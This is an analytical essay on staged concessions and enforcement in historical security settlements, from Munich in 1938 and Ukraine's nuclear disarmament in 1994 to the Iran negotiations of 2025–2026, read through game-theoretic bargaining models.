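### Munich, 1938

Britain, France, Germany and Italy signed the Munich Agreement on 29 September 1938. It required Czechoslovakia, which did not take part in the negotiations, to give up territory to Germany. The agreement was a territorial settlement and did not limit anyone's forces, but it is relevant here because the territory contained most of Czechoslovakia's fortifications against Germany.

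The *Munich Agreement* (1938, text from the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs) gave Czechoslovakia until 10 October to leave the Sudetenland, its mainly German-speaking border districts, without destroying any "existing installations". German troops would occupy four marked zones in turn between 1 and 7 October, and the remaining districts by 10 October. Czechoslovakia also had four weeks to release any Sudeten Germans who wanted to leave its army and police.

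WW2DB's *Meeting Minutes of International Commission on Sudetenland, 1 Oct 1938* (1938) shows that the commission in charge of the handover began arguing about the fortifications on the first day. The French ambassador argued that "installations" meant things like power stations, not movable weapons. He warned that the Czechoslovak army would have to leave heavy artillery behind for lack of time. The German chairman replied that, as far as he knew, nobody at Munich had discussed letting the army remove what it left behind. The commission passed the question to a military subcommittee. However the text was read, the tight deadline made Germany likely to acquire guns as well as bunkers.

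The handover took place in stages, but these did not protect Czechoslovakia as they can when both sides give something up. Germany owed nothing in return at any stage, so Czechoslovakia had nothing to wait for before giving up the next zone. The handover's ten days were also too short for Czechoslovakia to build new defences, so in Fearon's model the stages at Munich amount to a single jump.

#### The guarantee and the occupation

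Germany's annexation of Austria in March 1938 had already given it access to Czechoslovakia's southern border, where the defences were weaker. After the Munich Agreement, Czechoslovakia had little chance of holding out alone and had to rely on promises from other countries. In an annex to the agreement, Britain and France stood by an earlier offer of an international guarantee of the new borders against unprovoked aggression. Germany and Italy promised to add their own guarantee once the question of the Polish and Hungarian minorities was settled, but they never did.

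Britain and France could have enforced the new borders only by going to war with Germany, and Czechoslovakia could now contribute much less to such a war. On 15 March 1939, the day after Slovakia declared independence, German troops entered Prague and met almost no resistance. Prime Minister Chamberlain told Parliament that the British guarantee no longer applied, because the state whose borders it was meant to protect had broken up from within. *The Munich Agreement* (1938), from German History in Documents and Images, describes Hitler as having flouted the terms.

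#### Why Britain and France accepted the transfer

Powell cites Czechoslovakia's fate at Munich as an example of bargaining over a source of future strength. The next five months fit his description well, since Germany used its stronger position to take the rest of the Czech lands. His model would predict a war before such a large shift, but Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to accept it, partly because the land and forts were not theirs. Once its allies refused to fight, Czechoslovakia's expected payoff from war was so low that conceding may have been its best choice.

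British leaders also misjudged what Hitler wanted, or at least were unsure of it, and this is the strongest rival explanation. Powell himself presents much of the evidence for it. Shortly after the annexation of Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote that absorbing the Austrians and Sudeten Germans might be only the first step in a German expansion eastwards, but that this was "not necessarily so". Powell compares the British and French concessions of the 1930s to "screening", in which a state makes increasingly generous offers to find out what will satisfy its rival. By late August 1939 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, was telling Chamberlain that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

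Uncertainty explains the concession at Munich better than it explains the later war. Powell considers whether Germany fought because it doubted that Britain would stand firm. This seems possible for 1939 but is much less convincing for the summer of 1940, when Germany launched an all-out air offensive against Britain, which was already fighting.

Rearmament gave Britain another reason to wait. It was building fighters and radar stations, and its leaders could hope to fight on better terms later. If they were right, Britain's position would improve with time, even though the settlement itself strengthened Germany. A simple example combines this motive with the hope that the concession would satisfy Hitler. Suppose that fighting in 1938 was worth 4 to Britain, a lasting peace after the concession was worth 8, and a later war without the Czechoslovak defences was worth 2. Britain should then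 concede if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that Hitler will be satisfied. If rearmament raises the value of the later war to 3.5, a one-in-nine chance is enough.

A British government could therefore accept the transfer even if it thought Hitler would probably break his word. But Germany also rearmed during the year, and the occupation gave it Czech tanks and arms factories. Historians still disagree about which side gained more from waiting.

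The transfer helps explain how Hitler took the rest of the country without a battle, though he had wanted it before the transfer. Munich is therefore better evidence that a jump in military capability can destroy the giver's means of enforcement than that it makes the recipient want more.

### Ukraine, 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, it left more than 4,500 nuclear weapons in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. By May 1992, the tactical weapons, meant for shorter ranges, had gone to Russia. According to *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 heavy bombers remained in Ukraine.

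On 14 January 1994, Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed that Ukraine would send all its remaining warheads to Russia for dismantling. An annex to the National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) sets out the opening exchange. Within ten months, Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads, and Russia would deliver nuclear fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium for Ukrainian power stations. Ukrainian observers would monitor the dismantling. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to help with the costs and give Ukraine at least $175 million in assistance. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the talks, writes in his history of them (2016) that the Ukrainians welcomed American involvement because they expected "a friend in court".

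The security promises came in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, published as the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994). In it, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed that they would:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- refrain from threatening or using force against it
- refrain from economic coercion
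- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression, or the threat of it, involving nuclear weapons
- not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state

They and Ukraine also agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments. The memorandum includes no penalty for a breach, and Russia can veto any action by the Security Council.

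Ukrainian negotiators had sought a legally binding treaty or stated consequences for a breach, and they knew they had obtained neither, according to Mariana Budjeryn, who has written a history of the disarmament and was interviewed for *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Giacomo, 2022). Most of the clauses repeated existing promises, and only the duty to consult was new. The record of the January meeting in Moscow (Clinton Library, 1994) includes talk of "full guarantees of security" from Russia and the United States, which is much stronger than what Ukraine received in December.

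#### Whether Ukraine could have used the weapons

How much military capability Ukraine gave up depends on whether it could have fired the weapons. Moscow issued the launch orders for the intercontinental missiles. In Budjeryn's account, President Kravchuk asked specialists for a button that would block a launch, but they could not build one, so he had to trust the general in Ukraine who commanded the missiles to consult him. Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that no missile would launch without Kravchuk's order. On either account, Kravchuk could at most veto a Russian launch and could not threaten to fire the missiles himself.

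Ukraine had physical possession of the weapons. Retired Russian officers later told Pifer that only Ukrainian personnel had guarded the stored warheads. The dispute is therefore over how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control of them. Before the deal, *Time* reported that Russian officers expected Ukraine to need six months to a year to break the launch codes. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* cites unnamed Western analysts who estimated 12 to 18 months. The German Marshall Fund's *Despite the Threat it Faces, Ukraine Was Right* stresses that electronic locks left Ukraine without operational control. These accounts are compatible, because Ukraine could have lacked operational control at the time and still gained it later.

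Budjeryn agrees Ukraine could have gained control with some effort, but she doubts control would have helped much. The missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, which made them poorly suited to targets in the nearer parts of Russia. The bombers' cruise missiles and bombs might have been more useful, and the Russian officers in the *Time* report thought Ukraine was especially interested in these. But Ukraine could not produce new warheads, and it would have had to build the missing facilities during a severe economic contraction.

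A long effort to break the codes would also have given Russia a motive to attack before Ukraine succeeded, the kind of preventive attack that Bas and Coe model. When Kravchuk suspended the shipments of tactical weapons in early 1992, Russian officials threatened to destroy the remaining weapons where they were.

Ukraine may have given up its most usable weapons before the main negotiations began. An article in the National Security Archive's collection reports that Ukrainian officers could have fired the shorter-range missiles. In the forum with Pifer and colleagues, Polina Sinovets also doubts that the tactical weapons had electronic locks, though the evidence is indirect. If these accounts are right, Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent two and a half years before it received any written assurances in Budapest. By 1994, it had something closer to an option to build a deterrent, at considerable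 cost and risk.

#### What happened after the transfer

While the shipments lasted, Ukraine and Russia could each stop if the other did not deliver. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* judges that they carried out the Trilateral Statement fairly smoothly. The last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. The promise to respect Ukraine's borders had no end date, but after that month Ukraine had no more warheads to withhold.

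Ukraine did not invoke the Budapest Memorandum in 2003, during a dispute with Russia over Tuzla Island, or in 2013, when Russia used trade sanctions to discourage it from signing an agreement with the European Union. It asked for consultations in 2014, as Russian troops were taking over Crimea. The Russian foreign minister was in Paris, where the meeting took place, but did not attend. The American and British ministers issued a joint statement supporting Ukraine's sovereignty. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

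Russia broke its promises, and the duty to consult did nothing to stop it. The other signatories had committed themselves to do little. Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) concludes that Britain and the United States did not do enough, but they had not promised to defend Ukraine. Budjeryn thinks they could have used the memorandum better by presenting their military aid as a way of fulfilling it. This would have given the breach a visible consequence and might have made similar assurances more credible elsewhere.

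It is much harder to show that the transfer caused the invasions. Russia seized Crimea almost 18 years after the last warhead left Ukraine, whereas in the bargaining models a recipient uses its new strength as soon as it has it. Russia pressured Ukraine over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet in the 1990s, but signed a friendship treaty with it in 1997. The warheads also added little to Russian strength, because Russia already had far more than it needed and had agreed to dismantle the ones it received.

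Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their Soviet warheads too, and Russia has not invaded either. Budjeryn (2022) found that Belarus asked for no compensation or security guarantees before voting to join the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1993, and that its leaders saw the weapons mainly as a burden. Kazakhstan was more assertive and asked the United States to promise immediate help if anyone attacked it. The two cases suggest that giving up the weapons was not enough to cause an invasion, but they don't prove that disarmament was safe, since both countries had easier relations with Moscow.

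The best rival explanation is that Russia's aims changed in ways few people in Kyiv or Washington expected in 1994. Budjeryn found no widespread worry in Kyiv at the time about a major war with Russia, and the most outspoken advocate of keeping the weapons seemed more interested in deterring the United States. Pifer thinks Ukraine might well have decided differently if its leaders had seriously expected an invasion.

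A nuclear-armed Ukraine might have deterred Russia in 2014, but as Budjeryn notes, it would also have been a different country in other ways. Pifer thinks that if Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would have lost its close relations with the United States and NATO and much of its Western aid. We would therefore have to compare the real Ukraine of 2014 with a poorer and more isolated one, whose weapons Russia might have attacked in the 1990s. We cannot tell from the invasions alone which would have been safer.

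### Where the jump and slice patterns fit

None of the three texts specified a penalty for a breach, but the givers were left with very different enforcement threats:

| Settlement | What the giver lost | Main enforcement threat left | Time until the other side left or broke the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | The right to build bases in the western Pacific | Building more ships than Japan | Nearly 13 years from signing |
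| Munich, 1938 | A fortified border | A war by Britain and France | Five months from the handover |
| Ukraine, 1994 | The option of a nuclear deterrent | Help from other countries | Almost 18 years from the last shipment |

States accepted these transfers either because the loss seemed bearable or because refusing seemed worse. The United States kept the industrial capacity to win a naval race, and Ukraine gave up weapons that it could not yet fire. At Munich, other governments decided that Czechoslovakia would give up land.

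The Washington Naval Treaty fits neither pattern well. Article XIX changed the military position in one step, but Japan accepted a smaller fleet at the same time, and the United States regained the right to build bases when Japan regained the right to build battleships. This gave the United States more protection than Czechoslovakia or Ukraine had, since neither could recover what it had given up when the other side broke the terms. The protection was still incomplete, because the right to build a base is of little immediate use in a crisis.

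Munich was a jump for Czechoslovakia, but for Britain it looked more like one slice in a series that began with Austria, since no single concession left Britain itself defenceless. Unlike the declining state in Fearon's model, Britain was unsure at first whether more demands would follow, and it stopped conceding once it became convinced they would. This suggests that slices may keep the peace less reliably when the giver starts out unsure how much the other side wants.

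Ukraine delivered its warheads in stages, at an average of about 67 a month over the planned 28½ months. Even if Ukraine had controlled the warheads, most of the loss in its ability to deter an attack would have come with the final shipments, because a state with 200 usable warheads can deter an invasion almost as well as one with 1,900. Russia could match each shipment with a delivery of fuel, so it had little to gain by withholding the fuel it owed. But staging did little to protect Russia's most important promise, lasting respect for Ukraine's borders, because Russia could not fulfil that promise in instalments.

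## Historical offers of technology or money in return for restraint

Ukraine gave up warheads that were already on its soil. States more often try to stop a rival before it has built a weapon, and they may offer technology, fuel or money in return for restraint. The rival may take what it is given and build the weapon anyway, or the other state may stop providing it once the rival has lost its leverage. American governments have made such offers to most of the world, as well as to North Korea, the Soviet Union and Iran.

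### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of a treaty to keep nuclear weapons technology from spreading to more countries. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected that they would be accepting a permanent disadvantage for nothing in return. The two governments began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968 with new provisions on sharing civilian nuclear technology.

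In the final text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to make or acquire them. It must also open all its nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within 18 months of starting talks on the arrangements. In return, Article IV commits every member to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article IV sets no quantity, price or date, so the suppliers' promise is vaguer than the recipients'.

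Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may supply nuclear material only if the IAEA can inspect it. A supplier can also withhold further fuel or spare parts, but nobody can take back what the receiving country's engineers have learned. The receiver can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

#### A bargain over technology

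In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical model of a pact in which the leader in a technology shares some discoveries and others agree not to pursue its most dangerous use. They think the superpowers made concessions because several of the objecting countries could realistically have built a bomb instead. A 1958 American intelligence estimate had judged several of them able to do so within a decade. Most of the others were so far from a bomb that help with reactors was worth more to them than keeping the option open.

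In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing knowledge can work where cash would not, because the receiver keeps up with the technology and can rejoin the race if the giver stops sharing. A country with reactors and trained staff has similar leverage over its suppliers. If they cut it off, it has less reason to stay in the treaty and more of the skills it would need outside it.

The main objection to the bargain is that the skills that let a receiver hold its suppliers to their word also bring it closer to a bomb. India's test in 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not breach it, but it showed that civilian help could contribute to a nuclear explosive. Stafford and Trager acknowledge statistical studies that found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue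 weapons. Some of that link may run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. One of the studies also found that countries that joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme.

The historian Swango argues that there was no such bargain, because the United States did not commit itself in 1968 to helping countries that gave up the bomb, and it shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the recipients demanded the promise of help and would not have accepted the treaty without it. Swango himself records that they asked for something in return, so the two accounts are closer than they look. Aid became more closely tied to restraint after the Indian nuclear test, when most major suppliers began to require membership of nonproliferation agreements. According to research by Gibbons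 that Stafford and Trager cite, the prospect of aid persuaded some states to join.

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, but Kennedy's forecast was a guess, and many of the countries without the weapons had an American or Soviet ally to protect them. It is even harder to tell how much of the treaty's effect came from the reactors it offered rather than from its inspections.

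Iraq and Libya both ran secret weapons programmes while members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea left it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons. A receiver that thinks they have broken this promise can do little except threaten to leave, and most receivers would lose more from leaving than the nuclear powers would. Both sides have also accused each other over civilian technology. In a statement reproduced in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, American officials complained of "spurious claims" that suppliers were blocking legitimate programmes, and said that only states that keep the rest of the treaty have the right to peaceful technology.

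### North Korea, 1994

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, it gave notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. The Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994 ended the crisis that followed.

According to the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the international consortium that carried out the American side of the October 1994 accord, North Korea had one small reactor running, two larger ones under construction, and a partly finished plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors with a combined output of 2,000 megawatts, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The Congressional Research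 Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that light-water reactors are less useful for making bomb material than the reactors they were to replace.

The exchange had several steps:

1. North Korea froze its reactors and the plutonium plant under IAEA seals and cameras.
2. The United States began the oil deliveries, and the consortium prepared to build the new reactors.
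3. Once "a significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, North Korea would let the IAEA check its account of all its nuclear material.
4. Only then would the consortium deliver the key nuclear components.
5. North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants when the new reactors were complete.

The third and fourth steps, set out in Atomic Archive's text of the *Agreed Framework*, meant that the United States would not hand over anything that could run a reactor until it knew how much plutonium North Korea had already made.

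#### How well the staging worked

North Korea moved first, but it could easily reverse its first step. It kept the frozen plants and the used fuel from its small reactor. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it had agreed to store this fuel safely and not to process it at home. If the oil stopped, it could break the seals and start again. The United States also risked little. The agreed rate was about 42,000 tons of oil a month, so if North Korea cheated openly, the United States would have lost only the last few deliveries. This part of the deal is close to the matched instalments that work in theory, and the freeze held for eight years.

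The later steps were much larger. A reactor generates no electricity without its nuclear components, so North Korea would have to keep its programme frozen for years before the reactors became useful. It would also have to reveal its plutonium stock before those components arrived. If it had enough for a bomb or two, as American intelligence suspected, inspections would remove an uncertainty that may have helped to deter an attack, and North Korea could not restore that uncertainty if the United States later broke the agreement. The United States would have kept more leverage after its own last step. Light-water reactors burn enriched uranium, which North Korea was not known to be able to produce, so a supplier could still have withheld the fuel.

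In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) tried to make the long wait acceptable to Kim Jong Il by promising to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the money and construction for the reactors. If the project failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would seek to provide the reactors from the United States, subject to the approval of Congress. That condition proved important because Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won both houses of Congress less than three weeks later. The oil often arrived late, and the consortium did not pour the concrete for the first reactor until August 2002.

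By then George W. Bush was president. The United States had been pressing for inspections to begin sooner because the IAEA expected them to take years. North Korea could point to the text of the Agreed Framework, which did not require full compliance until much more of the reactor project was complete. The United States had also promised a formal assurance that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea. But *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* reports that a leaked Pentagon review of January 2002 listed North Korea among the countries against which the United States should be prepared to use nuclear weapons.

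In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. North Korea denied making the admission. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November, and in December North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. It argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had suspended its earlier withdrawal notice with one day left. It restarted the small reactor, and in 2006 it tested its first nuclear weapon.

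Neither side fully kept its promises under the 1994 Agreed Framework. North Korea's enrichment programme violated a joint declaration with South Korea that the framework reaffirmed, and the reactors North Korea was promised were years late. It seems to have begun looking for enrichment technology in the late 1990s, after the delays had started but well before the deal collapsed. It may always have meant to cheat, or it may have wanted insurance against an American breach. The same purchases would have served either purpose, so they don't reveal its motive.

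The Agreed Framework still kept North Korea's small reactor from making plutonium for eight years, and the two larger reactors decayed so badly that North Korea never finished them. The decay made a reversible concession permanent, though neither side had planned it. The freeze could not stop work at sites that inspectors were not watching, and this was where the deal was most exposed to a breach by the recipient.

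### Reykjavik, 1986

At Reykjavik, the United States offered to share a missile defence it had not yet built in return for the Soviet Union giving up its missiles. President Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to develop this partly space-based defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 tightly limited such defences, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to keep those limits while both sides cut their arsenals. He feared that a country with a missile defence could strike first and then block the retaliation. Reagan had already offered to share SDI before Reykjavik, and Gorbachev had not found the offer credible, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

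On the afternoon of 11 October 1986, Reagan made the offer again. "We are even prepared to share the benefits of strategic defense", he said, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session. He said the two countries could immediately sign a treaty committing them to share the defences as they eliminated their ballistic missiles. He also reminded Gorbachev that after the Second World War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it had offered to put them under international control. The Soviet Union had rejected that offer, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working.

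Gorbachev replied that he could not take Reagan's promise to share seriously. He said the United States was "unwilling to give the Soviets oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories", and that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution, and it would not happen". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

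Reagan returned to the subject the next morning, 12 October. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him proposing a "binding Treaty" and saying the Americans would share "out of our own self-interest", since a technology that everyone had would threaten nobody. That afternoon he told Gorbachev, "We will make it available to the Soviet side if it wants it."

#### Why Gorbachev did not believe it

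Gorbachev's argument about milk factories was reasonable, since a government that restricted exports of ordinary machinery was unlikely to give its most advanced military technology to a rival. The United States would have given up little by relaxing a few of those restrictions first, and doing so would have made the promise to share military technology easier to believe, but Reagan did not propose it.

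A deeper problem was that the Soviet Union would have given up its missiles before the United States had to share anything. Under the last American draft, which appears in the State Department's record of the final session, *Cold War* (1986), the two sides would halve their strategic weapons by 1991 and destroy all their ballistic missiles by 1996. Either could deploy defences after that.

A working missile shield would have made it easier for the United States to break its promise to share the technology. Without a shield, the United States had reason to keep the Soviet Union satisfied, because Soviet missiles could destroy American cities. Once it had a shield and the missiles were gone, refusing to share would have brought no comparable danger. If both countries had then rebuilt their missiles, only the Soviet ones would have faced a defence. Reagan's appeal to self-interest had some force,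 because a frightened rival is dangerous, but the shield would have reduced that danger too.

A treaty like the ABM Treaty, which was already in force, would have added little, because either side could leave that treaty on six months' notice. Reagan mentioned this right himself in the final session. The United States gave notice in 2001 and withdrew the following year. Even if Reagan was sincere, as he apparently was according to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), he would have left office almost eight years before the first defence could be deployed, and his successors would have decided whether to deliver.

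Some of Gorbachev's statements count against this explanation. On the first day he said that SDI did not worry the Soviet Union militarily and that the Soviet response would be different and cheaper. His scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could overwhelm a shield. On the second day he said that a space defence would "permit the U.S. to destroy the Soviet Union's offensive nuclear potential". He may have been bargaining. But the two statements are also consistent, because the cheaper response to a shield was more missiles, and the draft agreement would have abolished them.

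The talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand that SDI research be confined to laboratories, which Reagan refused, not over sharing the technology. Both men cited pressure at home. Gorbachev said Moscow would call him a fool if he gave way, and Reagan said conservative critics were "kicking his brains out". Savranskaya and Blanton note that by 30 October Gorbachev was willing to allow tests outside laboratories, though still not in space, which suggests that he was more flexible than he had appeared in Iceland.

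They also ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer to share SDI. They think Washington would have faced great public pressure to deliver and fierce resistance from the American armed forces. Accepting might have been worth trying, since it did not by itself oblige Gorbachev to disarm. Destroying missiles in reliance on the offer would have been much riskier. The promise was never tested because the United States did not build the shield. Reagan had acknowledged this possibility during the negotiations, saying that SDI might turn out to be too expensive.

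### Iran, 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift the sanctions they had imposed because of it. According to PBS's *What to know as Iran and the U.S. weigh holding a second round of nuclear talks*, the agreement capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, which is suitable for power stations. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

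The main sanctions on Iran ended in January 2016, only after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, taken about two-thirds of its uranium-enrichment centrifuges out of service, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. Iran could reinstall the centrifuges, which it had stored under seal, but it could not recover the reactor core or quickly replace the uranium. The United States could reimpose its sanctions within months, but it could not get back whatever Iran had earned in the meantime.

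Under the 2015 nuclear deal, if Iran broke its commitments, any other party could bring back UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. The Council had been useless to Ukraine because Russia could veto action against itself. If the United States broke the deal, Iran's remedy was to stop complying too.

#### Limits with an end date

The Iran nuclear deal capped the number of centrifuges for ten years and enrichment for fifteen, while some inspections would continue for longer. The Obama administration estimated that the deal increased the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. But in April 2015 Obama told National Public Radio that this time could shrink almost to zero after 13 to 15 years.

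Iran could therefore have come close to a bomb without breaking any of these limits. The United States and Israel faced a large shift in power at a known date, and such shifts give the declining side a reason to act early. Supporters of the deal answered that Iran could reach the same position much sooner without it, and that within 15 years Iran's government might change or the parties might agree on new limits.

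Critics argued that Iran would use sanctions relief under the 2015 nuclear deal to pay for missiles and for armed allies in Syria, Lebanon and Yemen. John Kerry, who had negotiated the deal for the United States, conceded in January 2016 that some of the money would reach Iran's Revolutionary Guards. When President Trump withdrew from the deal, he said that Iran's military budget had grown by almost 40 percent since 2015.

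The critics were right that inspectors cannot trace how Iran spends the money from sanctions relief. If relief brought in $20 billion a year, for example, and Iran spent a tenth of it on its forces and allies, $2 billion a year would go to activity the deal did not limit. It is less clear whether relief caused most of the growth that Trump described, because Iran had also funded its allies while under sanctions, and its military budget might have recovered anyway. The United States had also kept separate sanctions on the missile programme. The critics' argument was strongest for those who feared Iran's conventional forces and allies about as much as an Iranian bomb, as many in Israel and the Gulf did.

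#### The American withdrawal

Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. European governments wanted to continue the agreement, but their companies left Iran for fear of American penalties. Iran waited about a year and then began to exceed the limits in steps, reaching 60 percent enrichment in 2021. It was trying to win back sanctions relief by restoring the threat that had persuaded others to offer it, but the relief did not return even though the threat was genuine.

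Trump's decision to leave the Iran nuclear deal partly fits the bargaining models, because he acted before the deal's limits expired. Yet the withdrawal brought forward the nuclear progress it was meant to prevent, at least until the United States and Israel used force. Domestic politics explains the timing better. Trump had campaigned against the deal, and he could leave on his own authority because the Senate had never ratified it.

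#### Talks and war since 2025

When the United States and Iran negotiated again in 2025, the United States increased its sanctions after promising to pause them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In June, during the talks, Israel attacked Iran and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed* reports that the UN sanctions returned on 28 September (Davenport, 2025). The veto-proof clause had restored them as intended, seven years after the United States left the deal.

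Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In February 2026 the IAEA could not confirm whether enrichment had stopped, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that the agency still did not know the precise location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared just before the Israeli attack. Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began. Iran had reason to fear that if it told inspectors the location, the information might leak and give its enemies a target. Iran may equally have been hiding work on a bomb, and outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart.

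The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during nuclear talks, and Iran threatened to leave the NPT. A ceasefire followed on 7 April. By then the dispute centred on about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched nearly to weapons grade. Trump wanted Iran to hand it over, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*.

A June 2026 memorandum proposed that Iran at least dilute its enriched uranium and that the United States, in return, waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) adds that Iran would dilute the uranium at home under IAEA supervision and resume oil exports. The two sides would have 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, after which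 Iran might benefit from a $300 billion reconstruction fund.

An American president can cancel a waiver in a day. Iran could enrich the diluted uranium again, but only with working centrifuges, and it had said in November 2025 that the bombing had stopped all its enrichment. The exchange would therefore have left Iran much more exposed to a broken promise than the United States.

The 60 days ran out in August without a nuclear agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. In November the talks were deadlocked over Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, citing Al Arabiya, says Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the uranium and never resume enrichment. Iran was willing to negotiate over the uranium but refused to send it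 abroad, which it had done in 2015. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement, and asked what use a new one would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes". The American navy was meanwhile blockading the Strait of Hormuz, according to Trump's remarks in Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*.

### Promises the receiver could break and promises the giver could break

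| Offer | Who had to act first | What could be taken back | Whose promise failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Receivers, by accepting inspections | Future fuel and equipment, but not training | Some receivers'; arguably the nuclear powers', on disarmament |
| North Korea, 1994 | North Korea, by freezing its plants | The freeze and future oil, but not oil already burned | Both sides' |
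| Reykjavik, 1986 | The Soviet Union, by destroying missiles alongside the United States | Nothing exchanged | Neither, as there was no deal |
| Iran, 2015 | Iran, by shipping out uranium and removing centrifuges | Sanctions relief and most centrifuges, but not money spent | The United States', then Iran's |

Negotiators gave more attention to breaches by the receiver than to breaches by the giver. They wrote agreements that provided for inspections, the withholding of reactor parts and automatic sanctions in case the receiver cheated. If the giver stopped providing the promised money or technology, the receiver usually had no recourse except its ability to restart its weapons programme.

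How long a restart takes therefore affects both promises. Suppose the giver pays 1 a year, which is worth 2 a year to the receiver, and a finished weapon would be worth 4 a year to the receiver and do the giver 5 a year of harm. At a 10 percent discount rate, paying forever costs the giver 10 in today's money. If it stops paying and the receiver needs T years to finish the weapon, the giver loses 50/1.1ᵀ instead, so it does better to keep paying as long as T is below about 17 years. The receiver compares payments worth 20 with a weapon worth 40/1.1ᵀ, so it keeps its promise only if T is above about seven years. Both promises hold when T is between about seven and 17 years.

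These limits assume that the other side notices a breach at once. A receiver that can work in secret, as North Korea did on enrichment, keeps collecting payments while it builds, so it may cheat even when the work takes longer than seven years. Relief that the receiver can save or turn into weapons also makes cheating more attractive, because it reduces the loss when payments stop.

The giver may break its promise even if the receiver hides nothing. If a shield cut the harm from the receiver's weapon from 5 a year to 0.5, the giver would lose less by breaking its promise, even if the receiver could finish the weapon immediately. Gorbachev faced this problem with the offer at Reykjavik. Bombing a receiver's plants can also make it safer for the giver to break its promise, because it lengthens the time the receiver needs to finish a weapon (T). Since the strikes of 2025 and 2026, Iran has been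 less able to threaten the United States if sanctions relief stops again. Iran's remaining uranium would let it restart its program sooner, which makes the uranium valuable to Iran as a guarantee but also alarming to the United States.

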